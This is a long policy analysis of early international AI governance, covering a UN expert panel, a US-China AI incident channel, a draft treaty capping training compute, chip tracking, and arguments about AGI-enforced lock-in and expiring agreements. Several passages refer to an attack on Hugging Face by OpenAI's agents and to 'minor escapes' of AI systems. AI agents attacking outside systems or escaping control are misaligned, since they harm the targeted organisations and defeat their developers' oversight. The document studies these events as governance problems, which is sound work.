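### A UN panel and an annual dialogue

The United Nations includes every country that the network leaves out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

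The panel can assess evidence but cannot recommend binding rules, and the dialogue is a place for discussion. In an analysis of why cooperation on AI is difficult, Chatham House doubts that either can do much against the will of the major powers. It also warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to reduce a text to what the least willing government will accept.

Even so, Chatham House argues that governments cannot agree on rules until they share a basic assessment of the risks, and that they increasingly disagree about which evidence to trust. A multinational panel is a reasonable way to address this, but its findings will carry less weight in the United States, which voted against appointing it.

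### A channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. They met again in the United States in September 2026, in talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

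Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown why such a channel might be useful. If similar agents got into the control system of a Chinese power grid, Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

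A call from Washington about an AI incident would help only if the US government already knew what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. US reporting duties come mainly from state law, and the deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York are far too long for a government trying to stop a crisis.

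The two governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons. A narrow definition would be easier to agree on, but it could leave out the minor escapes that help engineers learn how a major one might happen.

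Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a more formal arrangement in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed a shared classification of risks, deadlines for reporting, a list of information to exchange, and some constraint on a side that failed to report. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could build trust with China before the federal government was ready.

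Bessent's aims were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. This would fall short of inspection, because each government would learn how the other tests its models without seeing the models or the results.

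### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would cover much more.

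It is also much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In Xinhua's account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is broader and vaguer than a rule about military operations. Neither version explains how much a person must do, and an officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine would have little control over the decision.

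The separate dialogue between officials was still to come when the leaders went home. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) urged the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. No public account had appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

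Placing AI within the trade talks gives the dialogue senior officials and frequent meetings, and allows the kind of issue linkage that Rabitz considers helpful. But it also exposes the incident channel to disputes over tariffs and chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to settle for its present position.

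### Two founders with different models

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later, China and 28 other countries created the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Görgen describes the organisation's purpose as multilateral governance of AI, with particular attention to the Global South.

Görgen does not name the other 28 founders or explain how they will take decisions, so the organisation's importance is hard to judge from his account. If a majority can adopt rules, members that rely on Chinese technology could give China a dependable bloc of votes. If decisions require consensus, the founders can stop later members from changing the first rules, but any one of them could also block new ones. China would gain something under either procedure, because other governments would be discussing AI in an institution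 it started.

The United States prefers to make policy at home and has supplemented it with voluntary agreements such as the White House accord. VOA reported that Trump said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report of 19 November in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant national regulations, which each country could write and change for itself.

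Washington has worked with other countries through smaller groups based on shared interests. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement, as a coalition for secure supply chains and economic advantage, with little emphasis on common values. The United States is therefore mostly trying to make a set of suppliers standard, while China is promoting an organisation in Shanghai where governments meet. A country that builds its data centres around American chips and services will find them expensive to replace, whatever it thinks of American policy. The Shanghai organisation is easier to leave, unless membership brings access to technology.

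Many governments want access to frontier AI most of all. Chatham House finds that developing countries largely lack frontier models of their own and put infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing separate rules. Some may join both camps, as Senegal, Serbia and Thailand did with the two lunar programmes, and their signatures would then be weak evidence of which rules they preferred.

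The EU has instead tried regulating its own large market and letting other countries copy its rules. Chatham House concludes that this approach has yet to shape AI rules elsewhere. Many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards direct relations with Washington and Beijing.

Even the name of the technology is in dispute. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". A rule about superintelligence could cover far fewer systems than a rule about AI, though the difference in names may be only branding.

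### A draft agreement to stop training larger models

The most detailed proposal for a freeze is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe it could cause human extinction and that developers are not on course to make it safe before they build it. Their agreement would postpone it for as long as safety research takes, potentially decades.

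The United States and China would lead the agreement because a halt by one country would achieve little. The researchers estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement therefore eventually has to cover every country.

A training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the lower threshold in about seven hours and the upper one in 29 days.

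These limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the permitted maximum. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times that maximum, and California's is a hundred times. The researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting a threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

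Enforcement would depend on tracking AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would then gather the chips in monitored data centres, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each centre was running an existing model or training a new one. Anyone who hid a thousand chips would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A secret project on that scale would need many more chips to finish sooner, which would make it easier to find.

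Limits on computing power would weaken as training methods improved. If better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ in two years and would no longer be illegal. For that reason, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. The ban is much more intrusive than counting chips, because it applies to ideas that a few people could develop on paper.

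### Whom the draft would hold in place

The draft agreement would let people go on using current AI, so the countries that already have the largest models could keep them. Other countries, such as France, India or the United Arab Emirates, could use American or Chinese models but could not afterwards train their own models of that size. The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar effect.

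Unlike the nuclear powers, the leaders would have to stop too. Under the draft, the United States would give up its lead, though that lead is worth little if the country can't extend it and others can study or copy what exists. China would lose the chance to overtake. Both would hold the first seats on an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and the council could admit other powerful states later. The draft lets a small number of states change the rules so that the council can respond quickly to new technology. The Antarctic amendment procedure, which requires 29 separate ratifications, would be too slow for a threshold that might need lowering every year.

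The same small council also creates a problem of fairness, because latecomers would accept permanent limits that two states could alter without them. The researchers expect nearly all countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, the offer of security and access to AI infrastructure, and a growing understanding of the danger. They propose sanctions against some that refuse, and the draft provides for disrupting a project that comes too close to superintelligence. These are ways to obtain compliance, but the only justification for giving some governments inferior rights is that everyone would be safer, which the nuclear powers have also argued since 1968.

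### Verification and the temptation to cheat

Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to training processes or confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It adds that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Scher and colleagues try to ease the access problem by letting the two governments verify compliance largely through their own efforts, without having to trust an international body. They admit that verification could still leak sensitive information, cost industry and financial markets a great deal, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

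Finding the chips may be harder than they suggest. The United States has used export controls since 2022 to try to keep advanced chips out of China. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would help locate the chips, which it does not do under the export controls, but its help would be least reliable if it were cheating itself.

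The controls are also an attempt by one early leader to hold a rival back without its consent. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy is the H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, and in November Washington restricted Chinese companies from renting better chips abroad. Gulf News says the latest measures have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. They have also encouraged Alibaba and DeepSeek to train on Chinese chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. As they improve, though, Washington will lose control over China's chip supply, and a future agreement will have to track production inside China as well as sales by a few foreign companies.

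Whether a party would want to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose a government values a safe superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at minus 500 (the figures are invented). If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, building the system is worth 90 minus 50, or 40, and the threat of detection and punishment has to outweigh that gain. At 20 percent, the value is 80 minus 100, or minus 20, and the government would not build the system even if nobody were watching.

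Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so they see little to gain from cheating. A government that thought extinction as bad as they do would be a much safer party to the agreement. But a leader who trusted his own engineers more than the survey averages would be tempted to cheat, and he would suspect his rival of the same confidence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages.

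### Whether durable rules have to wait for a crisis

Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing harms governments more than coordinating would. Until then, it argues, the two leading powers will put national advantage first, other states will seek access to their technology, and companies will know far more than their regulators. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council made a similar prediction about weapons, telling VOA that fatal mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to study beforehand how such errors might start a war.

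Events in 2026 give this view some support. The incident channel came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But it deals with the aftermath of an accident, as the first conventions after Chernobyl did, and does not restrict anyone's training. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme produced stronger rules, though their burden fell mostly on states without nuclear weapons. A crisis makes governments want to act, but what they adopt depends on their interests and on the proposals already available. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text partly for use in such a crisis.

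Other analysts expect more from small groups acting early. Anton Leicht, cited by Chatham House, contends that coalitions based on what each member can contribute may eventually prove stronger than those based on shared values. Twelve states settled the Antarctic rules without a disaster to prompt them, and eight began the Artemis Accords. For AI, a group without China can agree on testing methods or secure its supplies, since its members benefit whatever China does. It cannot agree to stop training larger models regardless of what China does, because every month of restraint would help China.

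Waiting for an accident is also riskier than it was with reactors. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the decisive accident could leave nobody able to write rules afterwards. A smaller crisis might divide governments as easily as unite them, since the country whose hospital or power grid had failed could mistake the accident for an attack. The rules that follow may therefore depend less on the scale of the damage than on whether Washington and Beijing can agree within hours on what happened.

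## How private ownership, speed of change and enforcement affect how long early rules last

American and Chinese companies would have to carry out most of any AI agreement between their governments, because they own the models and data centres. The governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty had an easier task because they ran the main expeditions themselves.

A treaty binds companies only through the national law of the states that join it, and a company can apply for a permit through a subsidiary in a state that has not joined, as The Metals Company did in the United States for deep-sea mining. Companies also have secrets to protect, so AI companies give outside evaluators less access than observers have under the Antarctic Treaty.

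A ban becomes more expensive once companies have invested. Suppose a company expects to spend 10 building a seabed mine that will earn 14 after running costs. A ban adopted before construction costs the company its expected profit of 4. Once the mine is built, the 10 is spent either way, so the same ban costs the company 14. It then has reason to spend more than three times as much fighting the ban, and a government would have to pay more than three times as much to compensate it. The states that banned Antarctic mining in 1991 faced only the lower cost, because nobody had opened a mine there.

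By the same calculation, a company whose right to the site comes from a rule would spend up to 14 to keep that rule in place. Early holders of internet addresses stood to lose millions of dollars under any rule that took back unused blocks, and businesses with well-known domain names had reason to oppose a new root. Private ownership therefore tends to entrench early rules that grant rights and to undermine those that withhold them.

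### First in the market, first in politics

Companies can also influence which rules come next. In *Regulating AI* (2025), Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes regulation of a new industry as a race. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But the industry also gains political power as it grows, and by the time policymakers know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it. Collingridge had warned that control becomes expensive and slow once a technology is established, and Callander adds a political reason for this.

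Callander argues that an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, directly or indirectly. That depends on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes their votes count. A rich industry with few employees and a bad reputation may have less influence than its profits suggest. Money can still bring considerable influence, though, and Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

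The first companies in the market are also the first to acquire this power, and they can use it against competitors as well as regulators. Suppose the leading AI companies all train their models in huge data centres, and a newcomer finds a way to train equally capable models on thousands of small, scattered computers. The leaders could lobby for a rule that all training must take place at a single guarded site, and defend it on security grounds. A newcomer that expected this would abandon its method and build a data centre instead, and the leaders' approach would survive without having been shown to be the best.

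Callander considers lock-in through lobbying worse than other kinds of technological lock-in because only the company that lobbied gains. When an early technology wins because its makers have had more practice, society at least benefits from that practice.

His chapter outlines a theory but does not test it against data. The history of American AI rules gives the first half of the theory some support, since the June 2026 executive order reportedly became weaker after the industry objected. The second half has less support so far. California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they burden the leaders and spare most newcomers, while a leader trying to block competition would want the opposite.

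One of Callander's remedies is to make market power harder to convert into political power. A legislature could create an agency for AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it, or at least decide early which existing agency is in charge, so that companies cannot pick a friendly one. He admits that the industry might capture the agency.

The other remedy is to divide the industry so that no single company has all the ingredients of political power. For example, the companies with the most money could be separate from those that employ many people and have a popular message. Competing companies might then reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against each other. But Callander cites his earlier work with Li, which found that more market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies to reveal what they know about possible harms.

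### A technology without a public foundation

The internet also had powerful companies, but its address system lasted. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that AI lacks the public foundation that made this possible. When ARPANET linked four university computers in 1969, an American defence agency set the research agenda. Federal agencies defined the protocols, and publicly funded universities built the technology. Companies entered in large numbers in the 1990s and worked within a framework the state had already designed.

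Private laboratories built AI models with private money, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, according to a Stanford count that Kim cites. Kim thinks governments have lost both their influence over the technology and their ability to see where it is going. The companies cannot fully tell them, because they find out what larger models can do after building them.

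Kim still thinks governments can regulate technology they don't own, and gives genetically modified crops, which companies also developed, as an example. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety. Kim suggests that governments make the same kinds of decisions about AI in public services, critical infrastructure, employment and credit.

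The crop example is encouraging for national rules but much less so for international ones. As Rabitz observed, governments with strong biotechnology industries wanted different rules from governments with weak ones. Crops also have to be planted in a field or shipped through a port, where an official can stop them, whereas a company can use a dangerous AI model internally for months before it sells anything. Until then, rules about what may be sold would not apply.

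Kim's history also explains only part of the internet's record. Public funding produced free, open protocols, which helps explain why later companies adopted them, but it did not produce agreement on censorship or surveillance. Early public funding seems to help coordination rules last, but there is little sign that it does much to help rules of restraint last.

### Priority for satellites that do not exist

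The allocation of radio frequencies and orbits shows how private ownership and early rules affect each other. A satellite is of little use if another satellite interferes with its signals, so operators need to know who may use which frequencies in which orbits. They file their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) through a national government, and whoever files first has priority. A later applicant must show that its satellites would not interfere with those in the earlier filing.

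The ITU sets launch deadlines to discourage hoarding. Press accounts of these deadlines look inconsistent because they count from different dates. According to Green Matters' *China Wants to Launch 200,000 Satellites*, an operator has seven years from filing to launch at least one satellite and seven more to launch the rest. *Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives milestones of 10 percent within two years, 50 percent within five and everything within seven. Forrester's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) puts the same milestones at nine, twelve and fourteen years after filing. The two match if the editorial counts from the end of the first seven years.

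In the last days of 2025, China filed plans for about 203,000 satellites, including 96,714 in each of two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2. Hill reported in *Is it time to review the processes for satellite filings?* that the applications for those two were submitted one day before the institute behind them was registered as an organisation. By June 2026, Forrester put the total China had filed for at 244,000, when the country had fewer than 2,000 satellites in orbit.

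The deadlines for the two large constellations work out as follows.

| Date | Minimum in orbit |
|---|---|
| End of 2032 | One satellite for each constellation |
| End of 2034 | 19,343 |
| End of 2037 | 96,714 |
| End of 2039 | 193,428 |

An operator that only just met each deadline would have to launch about 930 satellites a week in the final two years. China launched 92 rockets in 2025, a national record. At that rate, each rocket would have to carry more than 500 satellites.

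The filing can be valuable even if China never launches most of the satellites. An Indian company that asked in 2028 for frequencies overlapping with CTC-1 would have to coordinate with the Chinese filing, although China may not have any CTC-1 satellites in orbit until the end of 2032. Tim Farrar, a satellite consultant quoted by Green Matters, said there was "very little penalty" for filing this way. CTC-1 is further along than CTC-2 because its filing already includes a request for coordination with other operators, according to Maruccia's *China seeks approval to launch massive orbital satellite constellation*.

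Rwanda made a similar filing before China did, applying for 327,000 satellites in 2021. It had little effect on other operators because nobody expected Rwanda to build them. China is better able to build at least part of its fleet, so a competitor cannot safely ignore its filing. Grey (2026) argues in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* that states are now using commercial loopholes as weapons.

American companies are asking for similar numbers. SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to launch a million satellites as data centres for AI (Forrester, *Musk wants another 1 million satellites*, 2026). In July it asked for 100,000 more to provide internet connections (Jewett, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*, 2026). *1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026) estimates that companies have filed for about 1.7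 million satellites in all, against roughly 14,500 in orbit. It also reports a European Southern Observatory study that urged a cap of 100,000 satellites to protect astronomy, as many as SpaceX requested in July.

The China Daily editorial says that early movers can effectively lock up orbits and leave latecomers severely constrained. The equatorial states made much the same complaint in 1976, but they rejected the rule, whereas China used it, and the editorial defends China's filings as a routine step under the ITU's procedures. China's decision to follow the rule is good evidence of lock-in, because China is a powerful latecomer that dislikes the rule's result, though the decision also shows how little a country gives up by following it.

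Priority for the first to file is a coordination rule, and it has lasted because nobody gains from jammed signals. The rules under strain are the deadlines, which require operators to give up the option of reserving more than they can use. Companies with satellites in orbit have reason to defend the priority rule, but they and the governments that file for them have much less reason to support stricter deadlines.

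### How fast a compute threshold ages

A seven-year deadline is long for a satellite and far longer for AI, relative to the pace of change. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws rely mainly on compute thresholds, which are convenient because a company can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it. But a fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve, as Scher and colleagues recognised in their draft agreement.

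Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁵ operations today, the same as the EU threshold. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, in two years it will be 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³. Either way, a company could then build a model with that capability and stay well below the threshold.

Both rates are assumptions, and their results differ by a factor of 4 after two years and a factor of 16 after four. Nobody can observe the true rate directly, because companies keep their best methods secret and one capability may become cheaper much faster than another. A legislator choosing a threshold for 2030 would be guessing within a very wide range.

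Fixed thresholds also become too broad. As companies spend more on computing, ordinary models cross a threshold that once covered only the most advanced ones. A law can therefore regulate many harmless models and miss a dangerous one that someone trained with too little computing to reach the threshold.

The number of training operations also leaves out computation used after training. In *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, Tillman (2026) discusses spending more computation when a model answers a question, chiefly by letting it write out long chains of reasoning. He thinks this has probably sped up the general progress of AI and that it strains evaluations. Two customers could use the same model, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and get very different results because one pays for a thousand times as much computation per question. The threshold treats both uses alike, and a tester with a small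 budget may never see what the model can do with that much computation.

### Treaties take years

The Outer Space Treaty took effect 17 months after President Johnson proposed it in May 1966. The Antarctic Treaty took effect 37 months after Eisenhower invited other countries to negotiate it. The Law of the Sea negotiations opened in 1973, and the resulting convention took effect in 1994.

If negotiators had written a compute threshold into the first draft of each treaty, the computation needed for the same capability would have fallen during the space negotiations to about a fifth at the threefold rate, or a thirteenth at the sixfold rate. During the Antarctic negotiations, it would have fallen to about a thirtieth or a 250th. During the Law of the Sea negotiations, even at the slower rate, it would have fallen by a factor of ten billion. That figure is too large to take literally, but it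 shows that the threshold would have been useless.

Recent AI diplomacy has moved more slowly than the technology. When the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and annual AI dialogues, it scheduled the first dialogue for eleven months later. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, on which the best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent trend at about 14 points a year and finds that progress has been faster since 2024 than before. The rise in scores shows that the panel will report on a newer generation of models than the one it was appointed to study, though the index measures only test performance and cannot show how much more dangerous models have become.

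### Which rules age

Numbers and lists in early rules tend to become outdated first. The EU's code of practice names four risks that every signatory must examine, and adding a fifth would require a new text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of five nuclear powers has been out of date since India's test in 1974. IPv4, the older internet address system, fixed the length of addresses at 32 bits, and the supply ran out.

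A number in a rule lasts longer when it measures something that changes slowly. Nuclear inspectors have used 8 kilograms of plutonium as a benchmark for decades because the amount needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous AI model depends on human ingenuity, so it is a much poorer basis for a lasting rule.

An outdated number can remain in force for a long time, as the old address format has. An outdated rule meant to restrain behavior can also stay in force but lose its effect. For example, a developer that no longer exceeds the compute threshold can obey the law without changing anything it does.

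Procedures and duties to consult go out of date more slowly than numerical limits. The Antarctic Treaty's founders knew nothing of mass tourism or climate change, yet the treaty's regular meetings can address both. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires consultation about harmful interference, and it applies to a constellation of 100,000 satellites as well as it did to a single probe. It lasts partly because it requires little, since a state can consult and then do as it likes. A drafter who wants a rule to last can fix the procedure in the treaty and leave the numbers to a body that meets often. Scher and colleagues propose this for their limits on AI training, though it would give a few states control over everyone else's threshold.

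### Rules that AI could enforce

All early rules so far have depended on people and governments to enforce them, and governments have often failed to respond to breaches they detected. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do most of what human minds can do, might remove this limit. Early choices could then last far longer than any in the past.

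MacAskill imagines a single dominant country, company or alliance that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It gives this AGI control over the police and the armed forces, or builds all military and police robots so that they obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant.

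Two countries could bind themselves in a similar way. Each would have to show that all its military and police AI was loyal to their treaty, which would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its inner workings than exist today. If AI raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.95 and made a penalty of 100 automatic, a breach would benefit a party only if it gained more than 95 from it, instead of more than 50.

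Concentrated power would make early choices last longer by removing competitors. Countries, companies and ideologies have changed partly because others threatened to overtake them, and a world government would face no such pressure. MacAskill thinks rapid AI progress could turn a small national lead into a decisive one.

Space settlement could make early rules last even without a world government. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely. Allocating systems first come, first served would favour the groups that are most powerful when settlement happens, and auctioning them would favour the richest. Satellite filings create a mild version of this problem. The large difference is that a satellite operator can lose its priority if it misses its deadlines.

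Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to become secure for twenty more, and then for forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each stage. Its chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, is about 60 percent, and it will eventually lose power. But if it can use each stage to halve the risk in the next, to 2.5 percent and then 1.25, its chance of never losing power is about 90 percent. The argument therefore depends more on whether rulers can keep reducing their risks than on how secure they are at first.

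Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values or goals without any drift, and to build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill builds on their work and adds that people are fairly likely to do this, since rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves. He expects the range of possible long-run futures, measured by the expected variance in their value, to narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

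This lock-in is stronger than in the Antarctic or internet cases. An Antarctic claimant could leave the treaty but stays because it would lose too much by leaving, whereas dissatisfied people under an AI-enforced constitution might have no way to leave. MacAskill also includes rulers who could change the system but never want to, so he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence".

### Why early choices might still wash out

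The most common objection to lock-in is that history has been in constant flux, so the effects of present choices will fade like those of earlier ones. MacAskill answers that the causes of this flux may end. Societies have changed because rulers died, their successors had other values, new inventions upset the existing order and rivals invaded. Advanced technology might let rulers live indefinitely and design loyal successors, and eventually there might be few important inventions left to make. A long period of unpredictable change could therefore still end in a lasting order.

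This shows that a long record of change does not guarantee more change, but not that all the causes of change will end together, or before something upsets the plan. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that early rules for space might have enormous effects but that later decisions could easily undo them. It adds that advanced AI could transform governments, which would make today's space rules less likely to survive. On this view, AI may end the influence of early leaders in space even if it later entrenches other leaders.

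An AI enforcing a rule would also have to apply it to events the founders never imagined. Many of the oldest arrangements have lasted because people could reinterpret them. The Outer Space Treaty did not settle who owns mined ice, and governments have argued about this for decades without leaving the treaty. MacAskill's own example of persistence, the American Constitution, has kept its liberal values for over two centuries "in modified but recognisable form". A guardian AGI that consulted only the founders' intentions would prevent such reinterpretation, so people who wanted change would have to overthrow the guardian.

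The argument depends on developers being able to give an AGI a fixed goal and verify it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that they could not yet do so reliably. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could build such an institution soon, but weak evidence about what will be possible later.

### Whether early rules should bind for long

If early rules might last for centuries, it matters whether they should. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the best case for making binding agreements early. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources, made while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive advantage.

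Suppose two countries each have 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. If every tenfold increase is worth the same to both, a guaranteed 100 units is as good as the gamble, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. A deal that gives each country 5,000 units therefore provides fifty times the minimum it would accept. The two superpowers agreed not to claim the Moon for a similar reason, while each might still have lost the race.

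Waiting for better information can destroy the deal, because the benefit of an even split disappears as the winner becomes clear. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning values the gamble at about 4,000 units, so it still prefers an even split, which gives it 5,000. Once its chance rises slightly above 92 percent, it values the gamble at more than 5,000 and refuses the split.

A country might agree when its chance of winning is 50 percent, then break its promise once it is sure of winning. The essay suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither ever gains enough from a single breach to make it worthwhile, or could jointly build an AI-controlled force to punish breaches. The essay is more hopeful than not that this could work, but admits that a country might assemble the decisive technology in secret.

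The case against setting binding rules early is that the people who write them know too little. In 1494, within fifteen months of Columbus's return from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line that divided the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the lands they were dividing and didn't know that Columbus had reached an unfamiliar continent. The people who already lived there had no part in the agreement. The line is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. The online essay *carving up the future* tells this story as a warning to anyone who hopes to settle the long-term future during a rapid advance in AI.

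Latecomers can lose out even when an early allocation looks fair. The Forethought essay on early deals cites Russia, which gave all its citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became very rich. If governments shared out rights to space resources in the same way, the first people to understand their value could buy them from the rest. The essay proposes limits on how much anyone may sign away, perhaps 10 percent of an eventual claim, and procedures for cancelling a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it.

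80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that governments will later have better ideas about space and similar opportunities to act on them. That would favour waiting, but better ideas do not always arrive while governments can still act on them. For example, by the time governments understand lunar mining well enough to regulate it wisely, the owners of the first mines may be strong enough to block regulation.

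### Commitments that expire

Temporary rules let lawmakers act early and correct mistakes later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, so that no generation would govern the next. Because AI may compress decades of change into a few years, MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire once the world's computers have performed a certain amount of computation.

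His historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary rule can also take effect long after states agree to it. For example, they might agree now on limits to space mining that would apply only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

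Expiry dates have drawbacks. If one party has become much stronger by the time of renewal, the new terms will favour it, and both parties may race for a better bargaining position as the date approaches. A single party may also refuse to renew, as happened with the krill measure that lapsed in 2024. Or the leaders may get the time limit removed, as the nuclear powers did in 1995.

How long an early rule lasts depends heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree on its future. Automatic expiry favours parties that want no rule, while a rule that continues until the parties replace it, as the Antarctic mining ban will after 2048, favours those that like the existing terms. A default that neither side would choose gives both a reason to negotiate.

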